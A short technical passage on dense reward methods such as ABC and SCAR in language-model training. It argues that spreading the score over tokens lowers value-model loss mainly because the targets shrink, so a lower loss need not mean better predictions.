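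Spreading the score lowers the value loss, but a lower loss doesn't show that the predictions are better. With an even split, only half the score remains halfway through an answer, so the target there varies half as much and the squared error is a quarter as large. Averaged over the whole answer, the error falls to about a third even if the value model predicts no better than before. Chan and colleagues found a much lower value loss with ABC and attributed the better answers partly to more accurate predictions, but part of the drop in loss could come from the smaller targets.

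ABC and SCAR also change what the value model has to predict. At each prefix, it has to forecast both the final score and how much of that score will go to tokens the policy hasn't written yet.
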